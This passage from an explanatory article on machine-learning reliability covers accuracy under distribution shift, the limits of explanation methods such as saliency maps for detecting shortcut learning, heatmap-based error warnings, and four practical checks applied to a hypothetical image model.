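| Camera traps only | New locations | 63 | 0.536 |

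For shifts like the first three, it is sensible to choose the model with the best ordinary test score. But the line only shows how models compare with each other. All of them can lose a lot of accuracy on the new data and still fall on the line, so a high R² doesn't mean that any model's confidence remains accurate.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why the line appears. Each class is a cloud of points, and the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and the spread within each by γ. It also moves the clouds in a random direction. With many input features, a linear classifier then satisfies

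probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 95% accuracy drops to about 88% and one with 90% drops to about 82%, so the better model stays ahead. This holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. A clinic that marks every image breaks that condition because it changes the feature that the marker model uses.

Hospital data also produced the clearest exception. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on images from their training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital.

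Higher accuracy on familiar data can even accompany lower accuracy on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for different lengths of time. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy at familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one. The researchers found similar reversals, of varying strength, in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. The pattern disappeared when they pooled the ten networks and kept only one training length, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. However, accuracy on familiar data varied very little under ordinary training, and the reversal became obvious only with a method designed to produce unusually varied models.

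A spurious feature alone isn't enough to cause a reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. When the labels were clean, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted images rose together. They moved in opposite directions when the researchers corrupted each label with probability 0.5 and the networks memorised all the errors. Few real datasets have that many wrong labels, so the experiment is better evidence that a reversal is possible than that it is common.

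The usual benchmarks may also be too easy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many of them don't include the changes in spurious correlations that would hurt a model. Averages can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for groups of related images on which the positive trend doesn't hold, and found them in widely used benchmarks. Such a search could simply collect difficult images, so the researchers separated out the most frequently misclassified examples, according to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*.

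### Explanations and shortcuts nobody suspects

An explanation method might show what a model's prediction is based on, which accuracy can't. Carter and colleagues warn against methods designed to produce explanations that match people's expectations. If a network relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful method should show those pixels, while one that favours sensible-looking regions could hide the problem.

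In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanation methods on models with known shortcuts. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on one of these signals if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the class it had marked in training more than 85% of the time. They counted a model as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

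The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, scores for how much a prediction depends on a user-chosen concept, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. They compared saliency maps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

When the image contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it. For hand X-rays, the similarity between a simple gradient map and an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal models, which ignored it, with a similarity of 0.56. For dogs, the normal model's gradient maps matched the ideal tag map slightly better than the shortcut model's (0.76 versus 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

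Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
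|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, none of the explanations led them to reject the shortcut model. Saliency maps and concept scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the model. However, concept scores can only test for a concept that somebody has thought of.

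Explanations sometimes reveal a shortcut nobody expected, such as the source tag on the horse pictures. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether a model had learned a shortcut. They trained it on 70 models with the shortcut and 70 without, then tested it on 30 new models of each kind. When the explanations were heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98% on another. It often succeeded even when people could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in the heatmap. But it had learned from dozens of models with the same shortcut, and a developer looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't have those examples.

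Newer tools have not solved the problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that detecting spurious correlations remains a significant challenge. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal numbers into simpler features, can help find mislabelled data but often fail when the data distribution shifts.

### Warnings about single predictions

A hospital or factory would benefit most from a warning when a particular prediction is likely to be wrong. The size of the sufficient pixel set can't yet provide that warning, because studies disagree on whether wrong predictions have smaller or larger sets.

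Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, tried comparing heatmaps instead. Their networks inspect photographs of electrical parts and answer "defect" or "no defect". Grad-CAM draws a different map for each answer, while another method, FullGrad, draws nearly the same map for both and tends to highlight anything that stands out. The researchers measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two maps share divided by the area they cover together, and calculated

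ΔIoU = IoU(defect map, FullGrad map) − IoU(no-defect map, FullGrad map)

If the network predicts "no defect" but ΔIoU is above 0.2, a person should check the part, because whatever stands out in the picture lies in the area the network would use to detect a defect.

On the first test set, the network missed only one defect. This warning caught it but also flagged 21 of 105 good parts. On the second set, the network missed 19 of 110 defects. The warning caught 10 of them and wrongly flagged 64 good parts, while flagging answers with a confidence below 0.95 caught only 2 and wrongly flagged 13 good parts.

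Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that heatmaps are better than confidence at finding errors, but their method flagged five times as many parts. About 14% of its flags were real misses, compared with 13% for the confidence rule. A stricter confidence threshold might have caught more defects, so a fair comparison would set both methods to flag the same number of parts.

The researchers also altered each picture slightly to strengthen any signs of a defect before comparing the maps. With a second network, this caught all 14 missed defects, but the number of good parts that passed without a flag fell from 881 to 250. Staff would have to recheck 645 of 895 parts. Rechecking the same number at random would find about 10 of the 14 defects, so the method finds about four more for the same amount of rechecking.

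### If the conditions never change

Arguably, how a model reaches its predictions matters little if they are reliable. A test on held-out data measures average performance on future data from the same source, and the marker model is right 90% of the time at its original hospital. A factory with fixed cameras and lighting could check a random sample of parts by hand to measure the error rate, and stop using the model if the rate rises. These checks may protect the factory better than a heatmap that nobody can interpret reliably.

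The argument depends on whether monitoring would reveal a change soon enough. If a clinic starts to mark every image, the share of "diseased" predictions visibly jumps to 100%. If staff at the original hospital instead start to mark half of all images at random, the model still predicts "diseased" half the time with a confidence of 0.9, but its accuracy falls to 50%. Only confirmed diagnoses would reveal this drop, and they can take months.

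Introducing a model can change the conditions it depends on. D'Amour and colleagues point out that ink beside a skin lesion reflects a doctor's suspicion, and might not be there once the model helps make the diagnosis. Average reliability also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. The marker model misses every ill patient without a marker, even if the hospital's practices stay the same.

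### Four checks and their blind spots

Four practical checks catch different failures. The table applies them to the marker model.

| Check | Result for the marker model | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test on data from a new source | Accuracy falls from 90% to 5% at the clinic | A shortcut that also works at the new source |
| Remove or reverse the suspected cue | Accuracy falls to 50% without markers and 10% with the marking pattern reversed | Any cue that nobody suspects |
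| Separate results by subgroup | 0% for ill patients without a marker and healthy patients with one | Groups without labels or with too few images |
| Abstain when confidence is low | The model never abstains, because its confidence is always 0.9 | Confident errors |

Testing a model on new data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that data. A model that relies on chest drains, for example, might still score well. Developers should also test the exact trained version they plan to use, since another version with the same score may behave differently, a problem called underspecification.

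Removing or reversing a cue is the most direct way to test whether a model depends on it. Editing the image can itself affect the model's output, so a fair test also includes a similar edit elsewhere in the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches of X-rays.

Subgroup results are trustworthy only if the subgroup has enough images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports much higher group scores on the data used to choose a model than on the final test. A model could do well on a group of two images by chance. If 20 models each guess independently between two classes, the chance that at least one gets both images right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more than 99%.

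Abstention works when a model is uncertain about the images it gets wrong, but a strong shortcut can keep it confident even when it is wrong. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a study of language models, points out that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs fail for this reason. Developers can instead train several networks and abstain when they disagree, but this doesn't help if the networks have all learned the same shortcut from the training data, as with the four networks that all labelled bird feeders "hummingbird".
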